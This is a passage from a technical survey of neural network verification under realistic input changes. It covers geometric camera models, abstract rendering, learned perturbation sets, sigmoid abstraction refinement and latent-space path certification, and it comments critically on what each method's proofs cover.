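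The proof applies to a real road only if the road is straight and flat, and the side lines, centreline, road surface and sky have four known brightness levels. The camera must also sit at a fixed height, and each pixel must record the light along a single ray. A shadow, worn paint or a car that tips forward under braking violates these assumptions. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems with few parameters and an observation process that people can model precisely.

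They know of no practical way to tell whether a given image could have come from their camera model, but it is easy to check whether the image lies inside one of the interval images. If it does, the network's output on it is close to its output on some image that the model can produce. An image outside all of them is certainly outside the set that the proof covers.

### Sensors written as network layers

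A LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, has simpler geometry than a camera. Suppose a robot at position $q$ keeps a fixed heading, and a beam in direction $v$ hits a flat wall described by $a \cdot x = b$. The measured distance is

$$\frac{b - a \cdot q}{a \cdot v}.$$

Everything except $q$ is constant, so the reading is a linear function of position and can be encoded exactly as a network layer. The formula changes when the beam hits a different wall, so the floor plan has to be split into regions within which each beam hits only one wall. This assumes that the map is accurate and that surfaces reflect the beam, so a glass door or a parked trolley would violate these assumptions.

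Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, credit Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019) with the first steps towards formal models of systems with LiDAR. Their own paper formally models a camera on a landing aircraft. They represent the runway as two line segments, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and the camera produces a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels.

To get around the division by distance, they describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. Call these points $(\zeta_1, \zeta_2)$ and $(\zeta_3, \zeta_4)$. A pixel should light up if the line between them crosses one of the pixel's four sides. For a side from $A$ to $B$, the test checks whether the two ends of the runway line fall on different sides of $AB$, and whether $A$ and $B$ fall on different sides of the runway line. The second part needs the sign of

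$$A_x(\zeta_2 - \zeta_4) + A_y(\zeta_3 - \zeta_1) + (\zeta_1\zeta_4 - \zeta_2\zeta_3)$$

and of the same expression for $B$. Since $A$ is a fixed corner of a pixel, only the last bracket isn't linear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry make that bracket a fifth coordinate, $\zeta_5$, and the whole expression becomes linear. Comparing signs requires only absolute values, because $a$ and $b$ have the same sign when $|a+b| = |a| + |b|$, and $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

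The result is a camera made of ReLU layers whose weights come from geometry, not training. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it produces the same images as the pinhole model. That can't be exactly true, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, while a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1 when a line enters it.

The construction needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. Both runway lines in a 16-by-16 image therefore need 34,816 ReLUs, placed in front of a controller that has only 256. A 224-by-224 image, a common size for photographs, would need 3.4 million for each line.

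Santa Cruz and Shoukry used the combined network to check a simulated landing in closed loop. They divided the image coordinates into 4,096 cubes. From the aircraft's equations of motion, they calculated how far the control action could vary within a cube before the aircraft might reach a stated unsafe position. A verifier then had to prove that the network stayed within this limit. They report that the network was safe and that each cube took 76 seconds on average, which would total more than three and a half days. Each search covered two seconds of flight, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

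In this model, the world contains only two bright lines, and the aircraft's nose can tilt up or down but not turn sideways. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that they can't yet include noise in the image, so a single stray bright pixel would put a real image outside the input set.

### Rendering a range of views at once

For richer scenes, *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* mentions two geometric approaches. One divides the space of camera positions into image-invariant regions, within which the camera produces the same image. In the runway example, suppose each pixel were white or black depending on what lies at its centre. Every distance between 364 and 444 metres would then give the same row of pixels, and five rows would cover the range from 250 to 500 metres. The verifier could run the network five times and wouldn't need any bounds.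 The number of regions grows quickly as images get sharper and scenes more detailed.

The other approach computes interval images for ordinary three-dimensional models, which consist of triangles. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the one earlier method of this kind. For each triangle, that method computes which colours and depths could appear at each pixel as the camera moves. It then merges the triangles according to which could be in front. The method allows the camera to shift but not to turn.

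Li and colleagues allow both, using Gaussian splats. A Gaussian splat scene is a large collection of soft-edged coloured blobs. Software can fit the blobs to photographs of a real place, so nobody has to build the scene by hand, and the rendering formula is still explicit. The renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, computes its opacity at a given pixel, and blends the blobs from front to back. Li and colleagues bound each of these steps over the whole range of camera positions.

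The first two steps are smooth enough for the linear bounds that network verifiers already use. The opacity step inverts a matrix that describes the blob's shape, and standard methods give very loose bounds on the inverse when the matrix is nearly singular. Li and colleagues approximate the inverse around a fixed reference point, such as the middle of the range, and add a bound on the approximation error.

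Blending is difficult because the order of the blobs may change as the camera moves. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, merging the possible orders lets all three colours reach full strength together, and the upper limit for the pixel is white. To avoid this, Li and colleagues removed the sorting step. They write the share of light that reaches the camera from blob $i$ as a product over all the others,

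$$T_i = \prod_j \big(1 - a_j\,[d_i > d_j]\big),$$

where $a_j$ is the opacity of blob $j$ at the pixel, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are depths, and the bracket is 1 if blob $j$ is in front of blob $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each blob's contribution then has its own limits. Take a red and a blue blob, both with opacity 0.5, in an unknown order. The front one contributes 0.5 and the back one 0.25, so each colour lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The bounds still allow both to be 0.5 at once, which never happens, but they are far from white.

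The output is a pair of images, one with the lowest and one with the highest value each pixel can take. Li and colleagues show such a pair for a toy bulldozer as the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways. Their tool handled scenes of more than 750,000 blobs and ran 2 to 14 times faster than the earlier method for triangles. The user can process the image in smaller tiles to save memory, but this takes longer.

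In a later paper, also called *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass the bounds on to neural networks to certify their behaviour under changes in the scene or the camera's position. A plain interval image loses information about how pixels depend on each other, as in the runway example, so a network may fail the check because of images the renderer can't produce.

This approach assumes that the blobs match the place. Each blob in Li and colleagues' formulation has one fixed colour, so the lighting stays as it was on the day of the photographs. Fixed colours can't represent glare on a wet road, which moves with the viewer. A car that parked there later would also be missing from every image in the set.

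### Exact geometry or realistic images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, object that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric formula linking the state to the image. Their images of a runway, taken from a taxiing aircraft, also vary with lighting and skid marks. They replace the camera with a learned generator. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue against learned replacements because researchers have tested them only on samples, with no formal guarantee that they match the camera.

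Neither a geometric model nor a learned one comes with a proof that it matches the real camera. An engineer can measure a runway, calibrate a lens and list what a geometric model leaves out, which is much harder to do for a learned model. But a geometric model leaves out a lot, including weather and lighting, which cause many real failures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* argues that the alternatives to its approach, including formal models of the camera, either miss the variation in real images or are too hard to verify in closed loop.

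*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, which Shoukry co-wrote, addresses part of this. Its generator also takes its weights from camera geometry, but it draws flat objects made of polygons, such as a stop sign built from eight of them. The network estimates the camera's position and orientation from the image. The guarantee allows the real image to differ from the generated one by a stated amount of pixel noise, and an extended version allows other objects in the view. The conditions are still strict: the camera must be calibrated, the image must be black and white, the sign must have a known shape and be fully visible, and no two distant camera positions may give the same picture. The guarantee would not apply if, for example, a branch crossed the sign. The evaluation includes real images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records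 changes in brightness, and the errors stayed within the certified limit.

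## Perturbation sets learned from pairs of images

A change of lighting is hard to write as a formula, but easy to record by photographing the same room under two lamps. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator on pairs like this, each containing a photograph $x$ and a changed version $\tilde x$ of the same scene. The generator receives $x$ as an input, so it has to learn only the change. After training, it can apply similar changes to photographs that have no second version.

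### How the generator learns a change

Besides the photograph, the generator $g$ takes a list of latent variables $z$. The perturbation set contains every image it can produce from a ball of latent values:

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

This ball is as simple as the balls used for pixel noise, but the generator can turn a small step in $z$ into a large, coordinated change in the image, such as a shadow across a whole wall.

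The training pairs don't include values of $z$, so Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which trains three networks together. The encoder takes both images and estimates which $z$ describes the change between them, giving a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x,\tilde x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x,\tilde x)$. The prior network takes only $x$ and outputs a normal distribution over the values of $z$ to expect, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The decoder takes $x$ and $z$ and produces the changed image, so it is the generator $g$.

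Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,\tilde x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x \mid z, x)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,\tilde x)\,\Vert\, p(z \mid x)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z \mid x)$ is the prior network's. The model treats $\tilde x$ as the decoder's output plus normal noise of variance 1 in each of the $m$ pixel values, so

$$\log p(\tilde x \mid z, x) = -\tfrac12 \lVert \tilde x - g(z,x) \rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{m}{2}\log(2\pi).$$

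The first term of the objective therefore rewards accurate copies of $\tilde x$. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's, and is zero when the two match. Without this term, the encoder could assign the pairs values of $z$ that are far apart, and no reasonably small ball would contain them all.

The perturbation set uses only the prior network and the decoder. Wong and Kolter write $z = \mu(x) + u\,\sigma(x)$, variable by variable, and let $u$ range over the ball $\lVert u \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$, so the radius is measured in standard deviations of the prior network's distribution. They run the encoder on pairs held out from training and set $\epsilon$ to the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, which would leave out possible attacks.

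### What the theorem guarantees

Wong and Kolter define two properties a learned set should have. The "necessary subset" property requires that, for a pair $(x, \tilde x)$, the set contain an image close to the real $\tilde x$, so some $x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)$ must satisfy $d(x', \tilde x) \le \delta$, where $d$ is a distance such as mean squared error. A proof relies on the set containing the real image, and this property states that premise for one pair, with tolerance $\delta$. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires the average of $p(\tilde x \mid z, x)$ over the allowed $z$ to exceed a threshold, so that real changes are likely draws from the generator. Likelihood matters to a developer who samples extra training images, but a verifier must cover unlikely images too, so its proofs depend on the necessary subset property.

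Their Theorem 1 derives this property from the training objective. Suppose that for the pair in question

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\tilde x \mid z,x)\big] \ge R \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac12 \sum_i K_i,$$

where $K_i/2$ limits the divergence in latent variable $i$. Pick a probability $1-\alpha$, and let $r$ be the radius of the ball that contains this much of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Then some $z$ satisfies

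$$\Big\lVert \frac{z-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \Big\rVert_2 \le \epsilon = Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}, \qquad \lVert g(z,x) - \tilde x \rVert_2^2 \le \delta = -\frac{2R + m\log(2\pi)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $B$ is the square root of the larger solution $t$ of $t - \ln t = 1 + K_i$ for the largest $K_i$, and it falls to 1 as the divergence falls to zero.

The proof starts from the condition on $R$, which bounds the average squared error over the encoder's distribution by $D = -(2R + m\log(2\pi))$. A share $1-\alpha$ of that distribution lies within $r$ of the encoder's mean, measured in the encoder's standard deviations. If every $z$ in this region had an error above $D/(1-\alpha)$, the average would exceed $D$, so at least one $z$ there has an error of at most $D/(1-\alpha)$. The limits on the divergence keep the encoder's mean within $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$ of the prior network's mean, and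 its standard deviations within $B$ times the prior network's. Adding the distance from $z$ to the encoder's mean and the distance between the two means gives $\epsilon$.

For two latent variables with $K_1 = K_2 = 1$ and an average squared error of $D = 0.09$, $B$ is 1.77. With $1-\alpha = 0.9$, the radius $r$ is 2.15, and the theorem guarantees that a ball of radius 5.2 contains an image within a squared error of 0.1. With $1-\alpha = 0.5$, the ball's radius falls to 3.5, but the error limit rises to 0.18.

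All of this assumes that training reached $R$ and the $K_i$ for the pair in question, which is not guaranteed for a pair the networks have never seen. If no training scene contained a neon sign, the decoder may copy neon light badly, making $R$ very low and $\delta$ too large to be useful. Coverage of new pairs therefore has to be measured, and Wong and Kolter define their measures so that anyone can calculate them on test data.

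The theorem's radius can also be larger than the one Wong and Kolter use. Their generator for image corruptions has about 500 latent variables and an average divergence of 69.3. Even if the divergence were spread evenly over the variables, the formula would give a radius of about 43 with $1-\alpha = 0.5$, and no useful choice of $\alpha$ brings it near their radius of 28. The evidence that the ball of radius 28 contains good approximations comes from their measurements.

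The set may also contain images that no real change would produce. Training controls the average error, and a function with a tiny average can still have a very high, narrow peak. Wong and Kolter construct such a function to show that their objective doesn't rule this out. Random samples would probably never land on the peak, but a verifier has to include it.

### Digits, corruptions and lamps

Wong and Kolter trained generators for three kinds of change. The errors in the table are averages over test pairs.

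| Images | Changes | Radius | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Rotation up to 45°, resizing, moving | 14 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Twelve corruptions, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression | 28 | 0.005 |
| Indoor scenes | 25 different lightings of each scene | 17 | 0.006 |

Only the lighting pairs show changes that happened in front of a camera. Software produced the rotated digits and the corrupted photographs.

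The digit error is probably on a different scale from the other two. In a related test, the generator learned pixel noise of up to 0.3, and Wong and Kolter report errors of 0.25 or more. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even returning the clean digit unchanged would give a mean squared error of at most 0.09. The digit results are encouraging for data collection, because a generator trained on one changed version of each digit had an error of 0.10, about the same as one that saw new changes throughout training.

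On pixel values from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per value, or about 18 steps on the usual 256-step scale. The real corrupted photograph therefore lies near the set but not in it, and a classifier might treat it differently from the generated image closest to it. To cover the real photograph, a verifier would have to prove the property for $g(z,x) + e$, with every $e$ up to the size of the error. In the 2026 competition, verifiers often could not handle even a single step per pixel for the small transformers.

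For certification, Wong and Kolter use randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier's answer with a vote. The classifier labels 10,000 versions of the photograph, each generated by adding normal noise of standard deviation $s$ to the latent variables, and the most common label becomes the answer. If that label's share of the vote is at least $p$, no shift in the latent variables smaller than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $s = 3.19$ and a share of 90%, this radius is 4.1. The method works on large classifiers because it only requires running the network many times. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original classifier, and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

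Wong and Kolter certified 86.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2.7, 39.4% at 3.9 and none at 10.2, using the largest noise they tried. A quarter of the corruptions lie beyond 10.2. Distance in the latent space also depends on the type of corruption. A ball of radius 5 contains defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow, so the certificates cover mainly blur and compression.

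For lighting, the task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. The smoothed network labeled 30.7% of pixels correctly in ordinary test photographs, and 12.4% were certified correct at radius 7.35, which covers half of the lighting changes. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst images a search can find, kept accuracy at 35.4% over the full radius of 17, compared with 27.1% for training on the lighting photographs themselves. These last two accuracies were measured with attacks, so they are not proven.

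### One network from latent variable to label

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use the same kind of generator but replace the vote with a deterministic proof about the classifier itself. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, the property is that the classifier $f$ assigns $y$ to every image in $\mathcal{S}(x)$. Substituting the definition of the set gives

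$$\forall u,\; \lVert u \rVert \le \epsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f_j\Big(g\big(\mu(x) + u\,\sigma(x),\; x\big)\Big) = y.$$

The photograph is fixed, so $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are constants, and the tool computes them once. The encoder doesn't appear at all. If the decoder's first layer computes $W_z z + W_x x + c$, it becomes

$$W_z\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma(x))\,u \;+\; \big(W_z\,\mu(x) + W_x x + c\big),$$

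and the second bracket is constant, just as the photograph was in the brightness example. What remains is one network that leads from $u$ to a label. Wu and colleagues use eight latent variables, compared with 784 pixel values for a digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The obstacle is the decoder's last layer. Image generators usually end in a sigmoid,

$$\rho(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

or in its relative tanh, because these functions keep pixel values within fixed limits. Both are S-shaped: they rise from one limit to the other and switch once from curving upwards to curving downwards. Splitting a ReLU into its two cases makes it linear, but a sigmoid is curved everywhere, and no finite number of cases does the same for it. The generators in these experiments have one sigmoid for every pixel value.

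Some verifiers already accepted sigmoids and bounded each one between an upper and a lower line, but they could not tighten those lines if the proof failed. Most earlier work with learned generators avoided the problem by assuming that the generators were piecewise linear.

### Refining the sigmoid where it matters

Wu and colleagues adapt counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in software and hardware verification. An abstraction is a simplified version of the network that allows everything the real network can do and possibly more. Any property proved for the abstraction therefore also holds for the network, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning the real network can't produce it.

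Suppose a sigmoid's input $v$ can range from $-4$ to $4$. A line that stays below the curve over the whole range is

$$0.018 + 0.0177\,(v+4).$$

At $v = 0$, this line has the value 0.09, while the sigmoid's value is 0.5. The verifier could return a counterexample with $v = 0$ and a pixel value of 0.1. The tool computes $\rho(0) = 0.5$, which shows that the generator can't produce this pixel value at $v = 0$.

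It then adds a new lower bound that bends at the point of the mistake:

$$h(v) = 0.5 + \begin{cases} 0.25\,v & \text{if } v \le 0,\\ 0.12\,v & \text{if } v > 0. \end{cases}$$

To the left of zero, the sigmoid curves upwards, so its tangent stays below it. To the right, it curves downwards, so a straight line from the middle of the curve to its end at $v = 4$ stays below it. At $v = 0$, the pixel value must now be at least 0.5, which rules out the spurious counterexample. Since $h$ has two straight pieces, a verifier built for ReLUs can handle it. Wu and colleagues give slopes for every position of the spurious counterexample, above or below the curve, and prove that the resulting bounds are sound.

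The loop starts with two lines for each sigmoid and passes the abstraction to Marabou, an existing verifier. If Marabou proves the property, the loop ends. If it returns a counterexample, the tool compares each sigmoid's output in the counterexample with the true output. If they all match, the counterexample is real. Otherwise the tool adds at most 30 bent bounds, a limit that doubles each round, and calls Marabou again. Each bent bound adds two cases to the search, so it is better to add them only where a counterexample shows they are needed. When Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid finer bounds from the start, the average certified radius was smaller than with refinement for all six combinations of digit generator and classifier.

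Refinement gave modest gains over Marabou alone. On the smallest digit network, the largest certified radius averaged 0.104 with lines alone, 0.139 when Marabou searched over the ReLU cases, and 0.157 with refinement. Refinement also raised the average proof time from 8 seconds to 84. Across ten combinations of generator and classifier, it extended the radius by about 5 to 13%. It helped more on some networks with sigmoids in every layer. On one of these, with ordinary pixel noise, it raised the number of certified digits from 57 to 96.

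### Certified robustness by type of shift

Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each type of shift. They tested ordinary classifiers on 100 correctly classified images, allowing 20 minutes for each proof. The table gives the number of images certified at three latent radii.

| Dataset | Shift | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
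| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Software produced all of these shifts, including the fog, despite the paper's title. Several of the shifts have formulas, and a proof about the formula would make clear exactly which rotations or brightness levels it covers. The counts don't separate real counterexamples from proofs that ran out of time, so the remaining images in each row are not necessarily vulnerable.

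The radii are also small compared with the 14 that Wong and Kolter's rule for choosing a radius gave for their digits. Even on the generous reading, in which the limit of 0.5 applies to each of the eight latent variables separately, the proof covers about 0.05% of the values that the prior network's distribution would produce. The figure is 38% if only one of the eight variables affects the image. The ball is also centred on the prior network's mean, so it probably contains changes of typical strength. For example, if a generator is trained on brightness increases from 0 to 0.5, a small ball might contain neither the original photograph nor the brightest version.

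How a classifier was trained made a large difference. For shear on MNIST, Wu and colleagues compared four methods, each on 500 correctly classified digits.

| Training | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on generated digits | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial pixel noise | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
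| Worst cases from a shear generator | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for patterns that predict the label equally well across different groups of training data. It matched adversarial training in accuracy on generated digits, but the verifier could certify only half as many digits for it at radius 0.1. Accuracy on samples is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. The best-performing method was given the shift in advance. Some of its lead may come from adapting to images from this kind of generator, which real sheared digits might not resemble.

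The classifiers are small even for this field. The larger one for CIFAR-10 has two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues attribute the small size to the verifiers they rely on, which have since improved. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduces GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to sigmoid, tanh and other nonlinear functions by splitting their input ranges. GenBaB looks up good splitting points in a precomputed table, and it is now part of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition.

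The test problems have changed less. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) includes a benchmark from the Marabou team that places a shear generator in front of a digit classifier, and Ladner and colleagues still list it among the problems that tools attempted in 2026. Its 792 inputs match the 784 pixels of a fixed digit plus eight latent variables. Faster proofs on this benchmark would show that verifiers have improved, but would not measure how well a generator covers real weather.

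### Inspecting the counterexample

Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee is limited by the quality of the generator. They reply that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect. If the image is a believable truck in fog, the classifier is at fault. If it is a meaningless smear, the generator is at fault and may need more training data for that kind of input. A successful proof shows that the classifier is robust on a large class of images.

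The reply is convincing for images wrongly included in the set. But a missing image can never be a counterexample, and a successful proof produces nothing to inspect. If a generator ignores $z$ and always returns the clean photograph, the verifier will certify every correctly classified photograph at any radius, and nobody will see a strange image. A generator that has learned only thin fog has a milder form of the same fault. It will probably give a higher certified percentage than one that has also learned thick fog, because the verifier has less to prove.

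The published radii depend on the generator as well as the classifier. With the same small digit classifier, Wu and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.157 for one shear generator and 0.118 for another with twice as many hidden neurons. The second generator may change the image more for the same step in $z$, or its larger network may be harder to verify.

Wu and colleagues offer sample images and Wong and Kolter's theorem as evidence that their generators fit the shifts, though they acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. They propose that people also check the generated images. A reviewer can spot a smear by looking at the samples, but has to compare them with photographs of thick fog to notice that thick fog is missing. Wong and Kolter's approximation error quantifies that comparison by finding the image in the set closest to each real one. Wu and colleagues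 do not report this error, although their software could have produced as many test pairs as they wanted.

For real fog, each pair requires two photographs of the same street, which Wu and colleagues expect to be expensive to collect. The photographs must also differ only in the fog. If a parked car drives away between the two shots, the generator may learn to remove cars, and the perturbation set will then include images with a car missing.

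## Paths and regions in a latent space

Wong and Kolter's generators learn from pairs of images, which are expensive to collect. An autoencoder can learn from single photographs. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of latent variables, the image's code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. After training, the decoder also accepts codes that didn't come from any image. Suppose $e_1$ is the code of a face turned to the left, and $e_2$ is the code of the same photograph mirrored. The points on the line between them are

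$$e(\alpha) = e_1 + \alpha\,(e_2 - e_1), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and decoding them in order often gives a face that gradually turns from one side to the other. This is latent interpolation. The decoded images can serve as an input set, although nobody has written a formula for a turning head or photographed one.

Bound propagation works badly on this set. As with the rotated minus sign, a one-pass proof with linear bounds would also have to cover the average of the two heads, an unrealistic image in which both appear overlaid. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, avoid this with ApproxLine, a verifier that follows the line itself through the decoder and the classifier.

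### Following the line through each layer

ApproxLine builds on ExactLine, a method that Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019. A linear layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the method only needs to compute where the two endpoints go. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever one of its coordinates changes sign. The method cuts the segment at those points, so each piece stays straight.

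For example, a ReLU splits the segment from $(-1,2)$ to $(1,0)$ at its midpoint $(0,1)$, where the first coordinate changes from negative to positive. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the first half becomes the piece from $(0,2)$ to $(0,1)$. The second half, from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, doesn't change. Each piece gets a weight of 0.5 because it represents half of the original segment, even though the pieces now have different lengths, 1 and about 1.41.

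The tool uses the weights to calculate what share of the line satisfies a property. Suppose the classifier is right when $x_2 > x_1$. This holds on all of the first piece and half of the second, so the share is $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The calculation uses no sampling and is exact apart from rounding.

Verification becomes difficult when there are many pieces, and Mirman and colleagues warn that their number could grow exponentially with the number of layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur had found the number manageable for classifiers, but a better decoder tends to produce more pieces, which makes it harder to verify. If a decoder turned the line of codes into a single straight segment of images, one face would simply fade out as the other faded in. To show a head turning, the path through pixel space has to curve, and a ReLU decoder can only approximate a curve with many short straight pieces. Mirman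 and colleagues call the number of pieces the model's "generative resolution".

ApproxLine saves memory by replacing some of the pieces with boxes. Before each convolutional layer, it searches every chain of more than 1,000 points and encloses each run of short neighbouring pieces in a single box. A long piece ends the run, because a box around it would contain too many images that aren't on the path. ApproxLine then passes the boxes through later layers with interval arithmetic. The method would be the same as ExactLine if it used no boxes, and the same as ordinary interval propagation if it boxed the original segment at the start.

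A box keeps the total weight of the pieces inside it, but the tool no longer knows where in the box that weight lies. The share $P$ of the line that satisfies the property therefore has a lower and an upper limit:

$$p + \sum_{j \in \text{inside}} \lambda_j \;\le\; P \;\le\; p + \sum_{j \in \text{touching}} \lambda_j.$$

Here $p$ is the share that the tool can calculate exactly from the remaining pieces, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of box $j$. The lower sum counts only boxes that satisfy the property everywhere, while the upper sum also counts boxes that satisfy it only in part. In the example, the piece from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ would become the unit square, which satisfies $x_2 > x_1$ only in part. The limits would then be 0.5 and 1, while the exact value is 0.75. A lower limit of 1 proves that the property holds on the entire line.

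### Turning heads and adding mustaches

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector had 24,676. For each of 100 pairs of photographs showing the same person with the same attributes, they asked over what share of the line between the two codes the detector's answers stayed the same.

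ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and each computation took under 30 seconds. Exact propagation often ran out of the graphics card's 12 GB of memory. Sampling to the same precision, with 99.99% confidence, often exceeded the one-minute limit. A fast method that uses convex sets proved nothing. On handwritten digits, two more precise convex methods also proved nothing, while exact propagation succeeded but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

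In a comparison of four autoencoders on one mirrored face, even the worst provably kept 32 of the 40 attributes the same along the whole line. The other attributes did change somewhere on the line, so looser bounds weren't the reason for the failures. Adding a mustache, by moving a code in the direction that separates faces with mustaches from faces without them, left 30 attributes provably unchanged, including "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

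It's unclear whether the detector or the decoder is wrong on the remaining 16%. The detector may mistake a mustache for a beard, or the decoder may draw stubble along with the mustache. Mirman and colleagues say that a user who trusts one of the two networks can use ApproxLine to check the other. A user who trusts neither learns only how much the two agree.

The percentage is also easy to misread, because it measures distance along the line of codes, and the head may not turn at a steady rate along that line. If most of the turn happened in the middle tenth, a detector that failed on nearly every intermediate pose could still score 90%. The line may also leave the intended range, since fixing its two ends doesn't determine what the decoder draws between them. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the choice of path with a framework called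 GCERT, which represents each kind of change as a direction in the latent space. It looks for directions that have continuity and independence, where independence means that one change doesn't bring others with it.

### Taking the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), make three criticisms of placing a decoder in front of the network under test (an LVM is a latent variable model, such as an autoencoder):

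- The encoding may be loose or incomplete. The chosen set of codes may include images that don't show the intended change, and images that do show it may have codes outside the set.
- The decoder may reconstruct images poorly, and the proof then leaves out any change it fails to draw, such as added glasses.
- The verifier has to analyse the decoder as well as the network, which is expensive.

Their method removes the dependence on reconstruction and much of the cost. It doesn't solve the encoding problem, for which they offer measurements instead.

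They divide the network $N$ into an early part $F$, which turns an image into features, and a late part $H$, which turns the features into an answer. They then attach an encoding head $h$ to the features, so the code of an image $x$ is $z = h(F(x))$. The head is invertible, meaning that the features can be calculated back from the code. For every image whose code lies in the chosen set $Z$,

$$N(x) = H(F(x)) = H\big(h^{-1}(z)\big).$$

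If a verifier proves that $H(h^{-1}(z))$ is correct for every $z$ in $Z$, the network is correct on every image with a code in $Z$. This argument uses neither the decoder nor $F$. If the head is a linear layer, $h(v) = Wv + b$, its inverse is another linear layer, $W^{-1}(z-b)$. $W$ has to be square, so a code has as many entries as there are features at that point in the network. Hanspal and Lomuscio also check that $W$ isn't close to singular, because the inverse would then be inaccurate.

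Training still uses a decoder, because the codes need to be organised by what the images look like. After training, the decoder only turns the verifier's counterexamples from codes into pictures that a person can inspect, so its depth doesn't slow the proof. It also no longer matters if the encoder gives several images the same code. Since $h$ is invertible, those images must have the same features, so the network gives them all the same answer.

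Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of set around the code of an image:

- A segment joins the codes of two images, such as a face and its mirror image.
- An axis varies one latent variable that training has tied to a labelled attribute or a movement, such as rotation, and holds the others fixed.
- A region contains every code that differs from the image's code by at most $\epsilon$ in each latent variable.

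### Verified rates and speed

Hanspal and Lomuscio used segments between mirrored faces to compare decoders of different sizes with encoding heads attached at different layers. The classifier labelled gender in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each row of the table covers 100 queries.

| Placed before the classifier, or attached to it | Activation layers in the proof | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
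|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 8 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder | 9 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 11 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding head, 32 latent variables | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Encoding head, 64 latent variables | 2 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
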